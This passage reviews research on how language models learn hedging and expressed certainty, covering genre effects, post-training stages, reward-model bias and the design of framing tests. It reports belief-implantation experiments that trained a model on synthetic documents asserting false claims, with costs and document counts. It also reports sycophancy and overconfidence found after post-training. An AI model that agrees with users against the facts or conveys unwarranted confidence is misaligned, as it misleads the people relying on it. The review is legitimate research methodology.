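A more basic problem is that the search index doesn't match the models' pretraining text. Xia and colleagues used an existing index of Dolma 1.7 and list that corpus as the pretraining data for all the OLMo models. But *2 OLMo 2 Furious* describes a different mix, mostly web pages from a newer collection called DCLM. The pretraining results for the two OLMo 2 models therefore show how they respond to documents like those in Dolma, which they may never have seen. The first OLMo-7B came out in February 2024, about two months before Dolma 1.7, so it must have used an earlier version, although much of the text is probably the same.

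The post-training results don't have this problem, because Xia and colleagues built their own indexes of that text. Their ratios are still below 1 for OLMo2-13B and above 1 for the smaller models. This supports the difference between the models, but only for the later and much smaller part of their training.

The method could be adapted to hedges. One could take a sentence in which the model wrote "may" and calculate the gradient for that word alone. One could then search an index of the model's training corpus for discussion sections and news stories on the same topic, and compare their influence. If discussion sections had more influence on "may" and news stories had more influence on an unhedged verb such as "lowers", that would be evidence that the model learned to hedge from the conventions of each genre. Retraining without some of those documents could confirm it.

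### Changing what the model reads

Training two models on text that differs only by one genre can separate that genre's effect from the effect of ordinary English. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, did this for novels with BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words. They trained one version on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and about 7,000 novels. A model trained only on novels would have been less useful, because most of what it learned would have been ordinary English. They found that novels had a significant effect, especially on how the model generates characters.

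The same design would work for hedges, although the original study was not about them. One could add medical discussion sections to one model's training text and an equal amount of news to the other's, then compare the probability each model gives to "may" as the missing word in "The drug ___ lower blood pressure".

A more direct experiment is to add markers of certainty to the training text and see what the model does with them. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that other models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and some further material. Many of its answers come with a reasoning trace, a compressed set of working notes in which special symbols mark individual claims as certain or uncertain. About 20% of the main question-and-answer examples were meant to produce a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so that models would not learn to answer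 everything confidently.

The researchers trained four models on this corpus from scratch and asked each one what it knew about 500 Wikipedia topics. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split the answers into separate facts and checked them against the articles. The table shows the average score, from 0 to 1, when most of the markers in the trace signalled certainty and when most signalled uncertainty:

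| Model | Mostly certain | Mostly uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million parameters | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 350 million | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 600 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion, about 1 billion active at a time | 0.50 | 0.41 |

In three of the four models, the uncertainty markers gave some indication of how factual the answer would be. All four models also stated fewer facts when they marked more claims as uncertain. The number of facts per topic fell from 11.7 to 10.6 in the smallest model and by about 15% to 20% in the others.

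This is much better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be, because the models learned only from this corpus and must have picked up the symbols there. The markers also carried some information about accuracy, which shows that training text can teach more than a habit of inserting them.

It is harder to say how much information the markers carry. The scores closely match the paper's averages for the share of all stated facts that the article supports. On that measure, a fact that the article doesn't mention counts against the model as a false one does, so some of the drop could come from vaguer answers rather than more errors. The models may also have learned that certain kinds of topic, such as obscure people, usually get uncertain markers. The markers would then predict lower accuracy even if they had no connection to the models' own confidence. Comparing the markers with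 the models' internal confidence would help separate these possibilities.

The researchers also trained a 600-million-parameter model without the reasoning traces. Accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 24.3% to 22.0%, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. Because removing the traces removed all of the reasoning along with the markers, this comparison doesn't show what the markers contributed.

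A test on 600 articles outside the corpus gives a clearer sign that the models had learned when to hold back. The largest model declined to answer for about 67% of these topics, compared with 20% of those it had seen. OLMoE, a web-trained model with a similar number of active parameters, declined for only 7%. OLMoE probably knew many of the topics, which weakens the comparison. Of the facts it gave that the articles could confirm or contradict, 81% were right.

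SYNTH doesn't test whether models copy the conventions of a genre. Its markers are symbols in working notes, and the researchers did not make them more common in one kind of text than in another.

### Does the model learn the qualification or only the claim?

A model trained on many statements that a drug "may" cause headaches could learn that the link is uncertain, or just that the drug causes headaches. The most closely related experiments use warnings and labels instead of ordinary hedges.

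In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents that treated a false claim as true, such as the claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F. They normally used 40,000 documents per claim. In one variation, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also identified which parts were false.

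The notices reduced belief in blatantly false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but made little or no difference for more plausible ones. A model learned claims from the documents even though it could understand the notices. When the researchers asked it directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were false.

One kind of qualification did keep a model from adopting false claims. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats that began by stating that the claims were false and that the model must pretend they were true. Once they removed that instruction, the model no longer expressed the false belief. The researchers think the model had learned the claim as part of a role. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document than in a chat.

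Other experiments tested whether the documents' apparent credibility affected belief. Naming famous institutions, inventing institutions or removing every institution made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but this also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

These results don't show that models ignore hedges. A hedge is part of the claim itself, while a notice at the top leaves hundreds of words of flat assertion below it. The researchers also scored answers by whether they agreed with the true claim or the false one, and discarded ambiguous answers. If a model had learned to say "some bakers may use 450 °F", its answers could have been discarded or counted as agreeing with the false claim.

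In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) found that labels can affect what a model learns. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking each alias to a name. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag always fitted the facts elsewhere in the training text. For example, one might link "xyz" to Cleopatra, and another part of the text would say that xyz was a queen. Statements with the second tag never fitted those facts.

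The researchers then trained the model on new statements in which only the tag showed which ones were reliable. When asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on statements with the reliable tag. The effect was small but consistent, appeared only in models with at least 1 billion parameters, and grew with model size. But on one test, a completely new tag worked better than the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why.

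The two studies may be compatible. In the training text, the tags had clearly tracked which statements were true, while the notices in the cake documents probably had not. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found that the difference between tags shrank when the tags tracked the truth less reliably. Ordinary hedges are much less reliable than the original tags. If researchers in a field write "may" before nearly every interpretation, the word does little to distinguish the interpretations that will hold up, and a model has little basis for treating those claims differently.

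Training can also teach a model to hedge without teaching it new claims. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that splits a model's answers into separate assertions, estimates the model's confidence in each, and adds a hedge to match. It then trains the model on the hedged answers, which is meant to change how the model expresses its claims but not the claims themselves. This makes it plausible that pretraining could also teach hedging habits separately from facts.

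### The decisive experiment

To find out whether models learn hedging from genres, one could train two copies of a base model on the same invented facts, with each fact written up both as a news story and as an encyclopedia entry. Most of the hedges would be in the news stories for one copy and in the encyclopedia entries for the other. The two training sets would state each fact the same number of times and contain the same total number of hedges.

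The researchers would then give both copies new facts and ask for a news story and an encyclopedia entry about each. The table gives made-up shares of hedged sentences for three possible results:

| Result | Hedged-news copy: news | Hedged-news copy: encyclopedia | Hedged-encyclopedia copy: news | Hedged-encyclopedia copy: encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns the new genre habits | 50% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
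| Hedging depends only on confidence | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The base model's old habits persist | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |

The experiment needs both copies because the base model already has its own hedging patterns. A single copy that hedged more in encyclopedia entries might have done so before the experiment. If the pattern reverses when the training text is reversed, the training text must be the cause.

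A second part could test whether the model learns a qualification along with the claim. Researchers would randomly choose some facts to hedge in both genres and leave the others unhedged in both. Afterwards they would ask the model plain questions about all of them. If it hedged more on the hedged facts, this would show that it had learned the qualification too. Measuring the model's internal confidence would show whether its confidence had also fallen or only its wording had changed.

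No published study appears to have run this experiment, but much of the material for it exists. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to invent events and describe each one in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They removed questions that a model could answer without reading the documents. Some versions of the dataset leave one style out of training, so researchers can test whether knowledge carries over to it. However, the dataset lacks a controlled difference in hedging between the styles.

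In experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, models learned the facts least well from structured lists and better from varied documents, so a list of hedged sentences would be a poor substitute for full texts. They also kept the invented documents to 5% of each training batch, because at 50% or more the models seemed only to memorise them word for word. They warn that a model may do better on the questions partly by learning what the invented documents are generally like, so researchers should keep some events out of training as a check.

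The training text is unlikely to be too expensive to generate. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate 40,000 documents on one false claim, and models usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. A genre's hedging habits might take more text to learn, since the model has to apply them to new facts.

Training an existing base model further would show that models can learn genre habits this way, but not that they did so in their original pretraining. To show that they did, researchers would have to train the two copies from scratch. The SYNTH results suggest that each copy should have at least a few hundred million parameters, since the markers of the 56-million-parameter model did not indicate its accuracy.

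## How to separate the effect of post-training

An assistant's hedges may not come from its pretraining text, because post-training also shapes how it writes. Post-training usually starts with example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then uses judgements of which answers are better (preference training). Many models also go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Each stage could add or remove hedges in every genre at once. If an assistant uses few hedges in a medical discussion section, it may never have learned that discussions need them, or post-training may have reduced its hedging.

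Researchers can give the same prompts to the base model and to the checkpoint (the saved version of the model) after each later stage, and measure marker rates and accuracy for each. If the base model already has a habit, it must come from before post-training. A habit that first appears after preference training probably comes from that stage. Accuracy matters because a model that hedges less after a stage may simply be able to answer more of the questions correctly.

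Outsiders can run this test only on models whose developers release the checkpoints. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of how readily models agree with users, ran it on four open models. Three of them, OLMo 3.1 32B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B (a version of Meta's Llama 3.1), have a checkpoint for every stage. Post-training raised agreement with a user's stated view in all four. Prompts for a hedging test should therefore express no opinion, or a change in agreement could be mistaken for a change in certainty.

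Base models follow instructions poorly, so every checkpoint should get the opening of an article or a few example exchanges instead of an instruction. The examples should contain no hedges or boosters, because the model would probably copy them.

### A base model is not always pure pretraining

In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), Kou, Hou and colleagues ran a test of this kind for the word "wait", which models often write before they reconsider a step. "Wait" marks a change of mind, so it isn't a hedge, but the results show what a stage-by-stage count can reveal. These are the figures for OLMo 3 7B on a set of mathematics problems:

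| Checkpoint | Accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Released base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |
| After reinforcement learning on the base model | 84.9% | 12.68 |

The word became common during mid-training, a shorter stage in which developers use more carefully selected text, which for this model included written-out reasoning. Anyone who started with the released base model would have attributed the habit to ordinary pretraining. Hedges could enter the same way, so the count should start with the checkpoint before mid-training. The questions also need to be easy enough for that checkpoint to answer some of them, because at 0.1% accuracy there is almost nothing to compare.

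Kou and colleagues also examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from base models that did not use the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still almost never used the word. By contrast, 13 of 14 models began using it after fine-tuning on reasoning that contained it. This suggests that models mostly learn such markers from text, while reinforcement learning makes existing ones more or less common. The reinforcement learning results also show that a model can become far more accurate without changing how often it uses a marker.

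### Where the claim of overconfidence began

The idea that preference training makes models sound too sure comes in large part from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine chat models available in 2023, using 49 different prompts, most of which asked for some expression of certainty. On average, 20% of the answers contained a booster and 14% contained a hedge. When the prompt asked only for the answer, about 5% contained any such marker.

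The researchers then used the same prompts on models from earlier stages of training. They tested three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: davinci (base), text-davinci-002 (fine-tuned) and text-davinci-003 (trained on human preferences). They also compared Meta's LLaMA-2 base models with the chat versions, which had gone through both fine-tuning and preference training. The base and fine-tuned models used more hedges than boosters, while the models trained on preferences used more boosters than hedges.

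This evidence is suggestive, but neither model family isolates the effect of post-training. According to OpenAI's documentation, text-davinci-002 was built on a newer base model rather than davinci, so those two models differ in more than fine-tuning. The LLaMA-2 comparison can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of preference training. The comparison of training stages also counts epistemic markers without checking whether they correspond to accuracy, and it gives base models the kind of instruction they handle badly.

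To look for a cause, Zhou and colleagues tested one of the reward models that score answers during preference training. They asked it to score replies to questions about capital cities that differed in their wording, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's". They compared the scores with how often people in a separate experiment relied on each type of wording:

| Wording | Average reward | Share of people relying on it |
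|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| With a booster | 0.82 | 89% |
| With a hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, and a gap of d between two scores corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−d) that people prefer the higher-scoring one. The gap is 3.21 between plain and boosted replies, which corresponds to 96%, and 2.67 between boosted and hedged replies, or about 94%. So this reward model penalised boosters heavily as well as hedges. Training on it should produce mostly plain answers, which still sound certain, since people relied on them nearly as often as on boosted ones.

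The human judgements behind the reward model show a much weaker pattern. In the four preference datasets, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, while boosters appeared in 2.72% and 2.95%. In relative terms, hedges were about 11% less common in chosen texts and boosters about 8% less common. In direct comparisons, hedged texts did worse than both boosted and plain ones.

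Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty. But writers often hedge when they don't know the answer, so the annotators may have rejected some hedged texts for being wrong or unhelpful. To test for a bias against hedging itself, one would have to compare how annotators rate the same answer with and without a hedge.

### Rewards for high confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two versions of the same answer, one with a random confidence score from 0 to 3 and the other with a score from 7 to 10. The versions with high confidence scores consistently received higher rewards, even when the answer was one that people had rejected. This is better evidence of bias than the preference data, because the content can't explain the difference. But the study varied a number and not the wording, so it doesn't show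 that the same reward models would penalise "may" in the middle of a sentence.

When asked to rate their confidence on a 10-point scale, two fine-tuned models gave a range of scores before preference training and mostly high scores afterward.

The effect on calibration is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary preference training made it worse, but in their results for Llama-3-8B the calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. Accuracy has to be measured too, as one of these comparisons shows. On school mathematics problems solved step by step, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, and the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 43.7 to 25.7 points. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 98.5% before training and 99.6% after, so its calibration improved only because it got more answers right.

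### Example answers and automatic judges

Supervised fine-tuning could also change a model's hedging. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets: Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. Boosters outnumbered hedges in all of them except Tülu 3. However, most of the markers in every dataset but Aya were neutral or ambiguous, so the ratio of boosters to hedges is little guide to how certain the answers sound overall. Tülu 3 would be a good choice for testing whether a model learns the ratio in its fine-tuning data, since its data and checkpoints are public.

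Preference training can also increase hedging. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images, on pairs of answers rated by another model, GPT-4V. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected answers of similar length. After training, the number of hedges on three benchmarks rose 2.3-fold, from 1,874 to 4,263. "Appears to be" and similar phrases roughly doubled, and "seems to be" and its variants quadrupled.

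The counts after training are totals, not rates per 1,000 words, so longer answers may explain part of the increase. But the share of answers with at least one hedge also rose, from 11% to 55% on one benchmark. In another test, the researchers chose the preferred answers by how well they matched the image, not by GPT-4V's ratings. These answers had nearly the same number of hedges as the rejected ones, which suggests the extra hedges came from GPT-4V's ratings.

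Liang and colleagues treat this as a bias towards style. As further evidence, they added hedges, a formal opening and a filler sentence to 96 descriptions, and three newer judges raised their average scores by about 0.2 points. The test can't show which addition raised the scores. The increase may also have been reasonable, because the judges had flagged more than half of the original descriptions as containing something that wasn't in the image. If an image has no dog, "there appears to be a dog" may deserve a higher score than "there is a dog".

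The effect of preference training on hedging depends on who judges the answers and what the answers are about. Successive GPT versions have added more qualifications when rewriting scientific text, which suggests that post-training doesn't always reduce hedging.

Other stage-by-stage studies measure confidence in ways that don't depend on wording. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Tülu 3 8B from the base model to the final version and found that the rate of confident errors rose nearly 14-fold, to 3.83%. Here "confident" means that the model gave its answer a high probability, even if the wording was hedged. In *MetaFaith* (2025), the match between Tülu 3's wording and its internal confidence averaged 0.40 both before and after preference training, on a scale where higher is better. But the score fell from 0.45 to 0.28 on one set of exam questions and rose from 0.18 to 0.28 on a set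 of science questions. Xia and colleagues likewise found that post-training could make content influence stated confidence more in some models and less in others.

None of these studies counts hedges and boosters at every stage and in several genres. The models and checkpoints needed for such a study are freely available.

### Rules that developers write

Developers also write down how certain their assistants should sound. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec advise expressing uncertainty when that uncertainty would or should affect what the user does, especially when a mistake could have serious consequences. They rank responses from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, hedging improves a wrong answer but worsens a right one, so a model should hedge only when it has a real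 chance of being wrong.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. It also warns against needless caveats and vague answers given only to avoid controversy.

Both companies use these documents to guide training, so the documents are a plausible source of hedging that doesn't come from imitating a genre. But they describe what the companies intend and don't show how the models behave. Outsiders can't run the stage-by-stage test on these companies' current assistants because the base models aren't public.

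The rules could also produce differences that look like genre norms. A model that hedged more when mistakes could do more harm would hedge more in medical answers than in film reviews, even if it had learned nothing from medical journals. The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere claims but not to persuasive essays that a user has asked for, so a model that followed them could hedge less in such essays without copying essayists. Varying the stakes within a single genre would help, but a base model might also hedge more when the stakes are high, because people do.

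### Which genre differences would survive?

Post-training can change how often a model hedges, but the mathematics of preference training suggests that it could leave many of the differences in hedging between genres in place.

Take two answers that are identical except for a hedge. If preference training fully reaches its goal, it changes the odds of the hedged answer over the plain one as follows:

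odds after = odds before × e^(g / β)

Here g is the reward for the hedged answer minus the reward for the plain one. The setting β controls how close the model must stay to its earlier version. Hedges become more common when g is positive and rarer when it is negative.

If g is the same in every genre, training multiplies the odds by the same factor everywhere. The table applies this to the invented drug example from the start, in which the model wrote "may" 40% of the time in a discussion section and 6% of the time in a textbook:

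| | Discussion section | Textbook | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 40% | 6% | 6.7 |
| Odds divided by 4 | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.1 |
| Odds multiplied by 4 | 72.7% | 20.3% | 3.6 |

In both cases the model still hedges much more in the discussion section. The ratio of the percentages changes, but the odds ratio stays at 10.4. Researchers comparing training stages should therefore compare odds as well as percentages, or they could mistake a general change in hedging for a change in genre norms.

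Real reward models may treat genres differently. The results above come from short factual answers and image descriptions, so they don't show whether a hedge in a discussion section would receive the same penalty. The formula also doesn't cover supervised fine-tuning, which can replace the style of many genres with the style of the example answers.

Fine-tuning is probably the bigger threat to genre differences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed two post-training pipelines and found that each model's conventions emerged during supervised fine-tuning, while preference training changed only some of them. They measured features such as formatting and standard openings, not hedges. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models in five registers. None matched the human mix of linguistic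 features, even with up to three human examples in the prompt. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Reinhart and colleagues in which a Llama model without instruction tuning came much closer to human writing.

Assistants' writing varies with context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' writing in contexts such as news, school and Reddit, and found that hedges were most common in the neutral context, where they reached 1.81% on the topic of life expectancy. The neutral texts resembled the news and school texts in other formal features. This fits the idea that assistants have their own cautious default style and partly drop it when the prompt calls for a particular genre.

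If an assistant's hedging differs only slightly between genres, that is weak evidence that pretraining failed to teach the genre norms, because fine-tuning may have hidden them. A large difference that matches human writing is better evidence that the model learned it from human text, provided that the stakes and the developer's rules can't explain it. If the base model shows the same difference before mid-training, the difference can't have started in post-training.

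## How to test whether framing shifts hedging while accuracy stays the same

Outsiders can change the framing of a prompt and check whether the model's hedging changes while its accuracy stays the same. This test needs few resources and works on any model, whereas outsiders can't compare the training stages of most commercial assistants. It is hard to change only the framing, and some published comparisons also changed the difficulty of the questions or told the model how sure to sound.

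### One question, one change

The researcher puts the same questions to the same model in two or more frames that differ in a single respect. Here are some possible frames for the question of how many bones the human hand has:

| What changes | One frame | Another frame |
|---|---|---|
| Register | "hey, how many bones in a hand?" | "Please state the number of bones in the human hand." |
| Domain label | "From a pub quiz" | "From a medical exam" or "From an injury lawsuit" |
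| Role | "You are a newspaper columnist" | "You are a radiologist" |
| Wording | "How many bones does the hand have?" | "What is the number of bones in the hand?" |

The last pair is a control. Its two versions mean the same thing, so any difference between them shows how much hedging varies with trivial changes to the prompt. A change of role should shift hedging by more than this before anyone treats the effect as real.

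As in comparisons with human writers, the prompt shouldn't specify how sure the model should sound. One prompt in *MetaFaith* gives the model "a shy and bashful personality" and then tells it to use hedging language. That suits the paper's goal of finding prompts that make models express their uncertainty, but it would spoil a framing test.

A prompt that never mentions certainty may produce too few markers to count, as happened in *Relying on the Unreliable*. Most researchers therefore ask the model to express its confidence, which is fine if the request is neutral and identical in every frame.

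Each frame also needs several versions. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared two models' advice when they were told to be a native speaker of a language with their advice when they wrote in that language. The persona made the advice more tentative in all three versions of the prompt, across 12 languages. Its effect on expressions of certainty (boosters) was statistically significant in only some versions, so testing just one could have given a misleading result. The questions were about personal relationships and had no right answers, so the study can't show whether accuracy stayed the same.

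Measuring accuracy precisely takes a large sample. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 2,300 questions. Using the same questions in both frames usually makes the comparison more precise. The model may still get different questions right in each frame, even if the totals are equal. A stricter comparison uses only the questions to which it gave the same answer both times, so that accuracy is identical. These will tend to be the questions it is most sure about, so the researcher should also report results for the full set.

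Adding a condition in which hedging ought to change also helps. For example, one version of a story could say that a witness saw the thief, and another that a neighbour heard a rumour about who it was. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) used controlled stories to test whether models choose expressions that fit the evidence, and found their performance limited and not robust. If a model's hedging changed little with the evidence but a lot with its assigned role, that would be good support for the idea that the model follows convention.

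### Measuring whether the markers fit the answers

The hedging rate shows how often a model hedges, but not whether it hedges the answers that are wrong. Yule's Y measures this. Let a be the number of answers that are hedged and wrong, b hedged and right, c boosted and wrong, and d boosted and right. Then:

Y = (√ad − √bc) / (√ad + √bc)

Y is 1 if the model hedges only wrong answers and boosts only right ones, and −1 if it does the reverse. It is 0 if hedged and boosted answers are equally likely to be right. Here is a made-up example with 100 questions in each frame:

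| | a | b | c | d | Accuracy | Hedged | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 60% | 30% | 0.38 |
| Frame 2 | 36 | 54 | 4 | 6 | 60% | 90% | 0 |

In frame 1, ad is 1,000 and bc is 200, so Y is (31.6 − 14.1) / (31.6 + 14.1), or 0.38. In frame 2, both products are 216, so Y is 0.

Hedging triples from frame 1 to frame 2, while accuracy stays the same. In frame 1, 33% of the hedged answers and 71% of the boosted ones are right. In frame 2, 60% of each are right, so readers can no longer use the markers to decide which answers to check.

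Y is unstable when any of the four numbers is small. If the model in frame 2 had hedged one more wrong answer and boosted one more right answer, Y would be 0.12 instead of 0. The usual approximation gives Y a standard error of 0.10 in frame 1 and 0.17 in frame 2. If the two sets of answers were independent, the fall in Y would be slightly less than two standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it, but not the rise in hedging.

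An empty cell is a worse problem. If a model boosted only three answers, all of them right, and hedged at least one wrong answer, its Y would be 1 no matter how many right answers it also hedged. Y also leaves out unmarked answers, so researchers should report how many there were.

When a model gives its confidence as a number, the usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

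ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 80 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 20 answers at 50% confidence, of which 20% are right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.22. Its overall accuracy is 60%, so if it gave 60% confidence for every answer under another frame, its ECE would fall to 0. Its confidence would then no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, despite the better ECE. ECE should therefore appear alongside a measure such as Y that compares right answers with wrong ones.

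### Bosses, monarchs and school subjects

Ulmer and colleagues tested the effect of social roles by asking six commercial models 250 questions from TriviaQA in nine settings. In one setting the model played an employee who wanted to impress a boss, and in another it played a citizen at an audience with a monarch. They prompted each model for a short answer, with its confidence stated as a percentage, in words or not at all.

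In the neutral setting, most models used words, numbers or neither. In strict hierarchies, such as the audience with the monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty and often used both words and numbers, although the prompt allowed only one option. Calibration also varied greatly between settings.

Only the questions stayed constant across roles. The paper doesn't report accuracy for each role, so some of the variation in calibration could come from changes in accuracy. The roles also differed in more than rank. The scientist's description called for precision and evidence, while the suspect's mentioned avoiding suspicion, and either could affect hedging directly. Parent and child are a somewhat better pair because each answers the other in a separate setting, but their descriptions make the parent kind and the child curious.

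Another problem is that the paper describes Y, its measure of how well markers fit answers, correctly in words, but its printed formula multiplies a by b and c by d. The printed formula mostly measures how often a model hedges. In the example above, it would give −0.38 for frame 1 and 0.80 for frame 2, so the frame with useless hedges would look far better. This may be a misprint, but if the researchers used the printed formula for their results, the reported range from perfect to reversed use of markers would mean something quite different.

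Ulmer and colleagues also compared subjects, using the models' answers to exam questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice collection. The choice between words and numbers again varied by subject and model, as did calibration. They attribute this to the training data, which is plausible, but some subjects may also have harder questions.

Some subjects can be much harder for a model than others. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o answered 95.7% of college biology questions correctly but only 59.0% of college chemistry questions. A model that hedged more in chemistry might therefore be expressing its uncertainty accurately. To separate the effect of framing from that of difficulty, one could compare only chemistry and biology questions that are equally hard for the model. A better test would use questions that belong to both subjects, such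 as how haemoglobin binds oxygen, and change only the subject label.

### When the prompt changes the answers

A 2023 experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows why accuracy needs checking in every frame. They added 50 expressions to trivia questions, so that a prompt might end with "What is the capital of France? I think it's", and the model supplied the answer. Because the prompt already contained the expression, the experiment measured how the expression affected accuracy, not how often the model hedged.

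Adding hedges or boosters to the prompt substantially affected GPT-3's accuracy. Across four sets of questions, it averaged 47% after hedges and 40% after boosters. On TriviaQA it scored 42% after "I'm certain it's", 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", and 63% with no marker. On capital cities, "We realize it's" reduced accuracy to 14%, while many other expressions gave 100%. Zhou and colleagues found that much of the loss came from verbs such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that what follows is true.

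In all four sets, GPT-3 also spread its probability slightly more evenly over the possible next tokens after a hedge than after a booster. The expressions therefore changed the model's internal confidence as well as its accuracy. If a modern frame did the same, some of the extra hedging in that frame could accurately reflect lower confidence.

The effect was smaller in GPT-4, the strongest model tested. Its accuracy was 2.9 points higher with hedges than with boosters, compared with a 7.6-point difference in GPT-3. Current models may be even less sensitive, but checking this for a new prompt requires grading the answers.

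Changing a persona through training can also affect accuracy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which five models trained to be warmer made more factual errors and agreed more with false beliefs, while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. Researchers should therefore grade the answers from the framing test itself, because benchmark scores could stay the same even if accuracy changes.

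The same review cites a study by Milička and colleagues of 16 models in English and Czech, in which grammatical register varied with the model, the prompt and the language. A formal prompt therefore probably changes more than hedging.

### Experts and laypeople

Xu and colleagues came close to the ideal design for testing roles, because they measured both confidence and accuracy in each role. They had three models from 2024 answer science questions, ten at a time, as an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, they asked how many of the ten the model could answer correctly. All three models gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laypeople, while their accuracy stayed about the same.

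This is good evidence that a role can change stated confidence without changing accuracy, but the models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 10, not through hedges in prose. The low estimates may also have fit the role, since a real layperson would get fewer of these questions right. If so, the models predicted the layperson's score correctly but did not answer the questions as a layperson would.

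The models also took on demographic roles. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet underestimated their scores in every role, while GPT-4o's estimates were more even. The findings on race are hard to use because the paper describes the Asian persona as more confident in one place and less confident in another.

Expert roles may affect a model's words differently from its numbers. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that expert roles made answers longer without adding information in proportion, and offers as one interpretation that they encourage more cautious language. If so, a model could estimate a higher score as an expert while hedging more in its sentences. This would fit imitation of expert writing, in which authors may hedge even claims they are convinced of. The idea still needs to be tested by counting hedges and asking the model for numbers in the same frames.

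### Keeping the answer or the evidence fixed

The most reliable way to keep accuracy constant is to supply the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models MMLU questions with an answer filled in. The answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply in one frame and as part of the user's message in the other. The researchers then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They repeated this for each of the four options, so exactly a quarter of the answers were right in both frames.

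Confidence was measured on a seven-step verbal scale, from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers from 0 to 100. It averaged 26.8 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The difference was 22.2 points for GPT-5.2, so newer commercial models can show the effect too. Among the open models, it ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46.1 for Qwen3 30B.

The models were also overconfident in both frames. Exactly one of the four options is correct, so the confidence ratings should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the average total was between 135% and 243% for the user's answers and between 198% and 315% for the model's own.

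Since accuracy could not change, this is the clearest case of framing altering expressed certainty. But the frames also differed in whether the question was about "your answer" or "the answer", at least when the researchers asked for a percentage. Choosing a step on a scale is also a different task from writing a hedged sentence, and a frame could affect the two differently.

The chat format has a smaller effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave the six assistants the same questions with and without it, and measured confidence from the probability they assigned to each option. The format raised accuracy by 1.1 points and ECE by 2.7.

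The user's confidence may also influence the model. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani that found such an effect. In a framing test, the user shouldn't suggest an answer, because models often agree with users and their accuracy would then depend on whether the suggestion was right. The user can say "I have no idea about this one" or "I'm fairly sure I know this one" to express different levels of confidence without suggesting an answer.

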